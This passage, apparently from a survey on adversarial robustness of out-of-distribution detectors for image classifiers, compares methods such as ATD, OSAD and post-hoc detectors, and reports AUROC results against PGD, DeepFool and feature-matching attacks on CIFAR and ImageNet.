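Attacking both groups is a severe test because the attacker can move their scores in opposite directions. Every earlier method in the table did worse than guessing. ATOM and ALOE did about as well as guessing even when the attacker altered only the OOD images, an attack both were trained to resist.

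ATD is Azizmalayeri and colleagues' own method. It takes features from an adversarially trained classifier and feeds them to a second network that classifies the input as in-distribution or OOD. That network trains on attacked CIFAR-10 images, attacked outliers and artificial features from a generator. The generator is trained to produce features that the second network classifies as in-distribution, so it supplies a wider range of OOD examples than the outliers alone.

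ATD's developers tested it with 100 PGD steps, compared with 10 for most of its rivals. They also tried perturbations computed on the other networks, which had little effect. But these are the developers' own tests, and attacks such as AutoAttack have often lowered the scores of defences that withstood PGD. On CIFAR-100, ATD's AUROC was only 0.553 when both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs were attacked.

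Azizmalayeri and colleagues also checked whether an attack on labels disturbs a detector. They used OSAD, which combines adversarial training with layers that remove noise and an autoencoder loss. Its developers had tested it by attacking the classifier. The results for attacked CIFAR-10 images were:

| What the attack targeted | OSAD's classification accuracy | OSAD's detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|
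| The label | 41.9% | 0.813 |
| The detector's score | 77.7% | 0.544 |

Without an attack, the AUROC was 0.827, so the attack on labels barely affected detection. OSAD's original test therefore gave little information about how well its detector would work against an attack aimed at it.

### Detectors added after training

Many OOD detectors work on a trained classifier without retraining it. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether 16 of these detectors could recognise images that fool the classifier. The attacker ignored the detector and tried only to change the classifier's label for an in-distribution image.

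None of the 16 detectors did well in every test. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, with a radius of 4/255, 12 of them had an AUROC below 0.1 against PGD, meaning they nearly always scored the attacked image as more typical of ImageNet than a clean one. PGD tends to push the wrong class's logit very high, and many detectors treat a high logit as a sign of a familiar input.

The two detectors based on Mahalanobis distance were the exceptions, with AUROCs of about 0.95 and 1.00. But they scored only 0.65 and 0.49 against DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary. A detector that relies on how far PGD pushes the features can miss an attack that stops as soon as the label changes.

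Whether these results count as failures depends on the meaning of "robust". Lorenz and colleagues distinguish attacks on the classifier from attacks on the detector, and they want a detector to flag images produced by attacks on the classifier. By ALOE's definition, a detector should accept those images. Lorenz and colleagues also adopt ALOE's rule that small perturbations do not change whether an input is in-distribution, which is hard to reconcile with their test.

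Users cannot rely on these detectors to protect them from wrong labels. Lorenz and colleagues recommend that developers at least test against strong attacks such as PGD. They would also like developers to test on ImageNet instead of only CIFAR-10, and to use attacks designed for the particular detector.

### Whether robust classification helps detection

Adversarially trained features seem to help a detector. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues rebuilt ATD on features from a normally trained classifier, its AUROC with both groups under attack fell from 0.693 to 0.029. With robust features but no adversarial training of the detector itself, the AUROC was 0.511, so good protection required both.

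Megyeri (2023), in *Applications of Adversarial Robustness Analysis in Machine Learning*, measured how much adversarial training achieves without outliers. He trained CIFAR-10 networks against PGD, with or without attacked outliers from Tiny Images, a huge collection of small pictures from which he had removed the CIFAR-10 classes. For his largest network in this comparison, the average AUROC was:

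| Images attacked at test time | Without outliers | With attacked outliers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| OOD only | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Both groups | 0.43 | 0.65 |

Adversarial training alone left the detector worse than guessing in the hardest test.

Karunanayake and colleagues warn that adding OOD data to adversarial training may make a network generalise less well on in-distribution images, but Megyeri found no such loss. On MNIST, robust accuracy was 92.4% without outliers and 91.4–92.8% with them. On CIFAR-10, outliers from Tiny Images improved robust accuracy and left clean accuracy about the same. The two defences are therefore compatible, at least on these datasets, and can even support each other, but neither can replace the other.

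### Unseen kinds of OOD input

A detector trained on attacked outliers may learn to recognise only those outliers. Megyeri tested this by training the same network with different outliers and attacking both groups of images at test time. One set of training outliers was synthetic noise of the kind Hein and colleagues had designed.

| Outliers used in training | Tiny Images | Synthetic noise | Uniform noise |
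|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Synthetic noise | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| Tiny Images | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.98 |

Training on synthetic noise made detection of more synthetic noise almost perfect but did not improve detection of uniform noise, although a person might struggle to explain why the two should be so different. Training on Tiny Images worked better overall but did little to improve detection of synthetic noise.

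Averages can also hide large differences between classes. Megyeri treated each of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 as a separate OOD dataset. Networks trained with Tiny Images usually detected flowers, food containers and household electrical devices with an AUROC of at least 0.7. For most land mammals and reptiles, they did little better than chance, whatever the size of the network. CIFAR-10 contains cats, dogs, deer, horses and frogs, so these OOD animals resemble classes that the network is supposed to accept. Less predictably, the networks often classified mushrooms as frogs and babies as dogs.

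GOOD's success with letters shows that protection can extend to unseen inputs, but Megyeri's results show that it often does not. A high average over a few datasets is therefore weak evidence that a defence will work on other kinds of OOD image. Certification does not solve this problem, because a guarantee applies only around the inputs for which someone has calculated it.

### From raised scores to matched features

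Nearly all the tests of these defences used attacks that raise a detector's score or the classifier's confidence. Resistance to such attacks implies resistance to feature matching only under strict conditions.

Suppose a detector computes its score from an image's features alone, accepts anything above 0.5, and gives a certain photograph 0.9. If a proof shows that no image within the allowed radius of an X-ray can score above 0.4, then no image in that region can have exactly the same features as the photograph, because it would also score 0.9. The same holds for any other photograph the detector accepts, since it must score above 0.5.

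Feature matching may succeed even where PGD on the score gets stuck, because the two searches follow different gradients. The choice of objective can matter a lot. Hu and Pang's attack on ATOM did far better when it copied a genuine image's outputs than when it targeted only the label, so a defender who had run only the label-targeting version would have greatly overestimated ATOM's robustness.

A defence against one attack may also fail against the other because it covers too small a radius. On CIFAR-10, a change within an L∞ radius of 8/255 has an L2 length of at most 1.74. Liang and colleagues allowed an L2 length of 10 in their CIFAR-10 attacks, so even a defence proven to work within 8/255 would leave most of the region they allowed uncovered.

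Engstrom and colleagues found the features of an adversarially trained network hard to match. Liang and colleagues still fooled an ensemble of six such networks, probably because they allowed much larger changes and had to match only the logits.

Liang and colleagues tried feature matching on only one of the OOD defences in this section, CCU, so the results above do not show whether ACET, GOOD, ALOE or ATD would withstand it. A fair test would run both attacks from the same OOD images, with the same norm and radius, and count how many altered images the detector accepts. People would also need to check the altered images, since some might no longer be OOD at a large radius.
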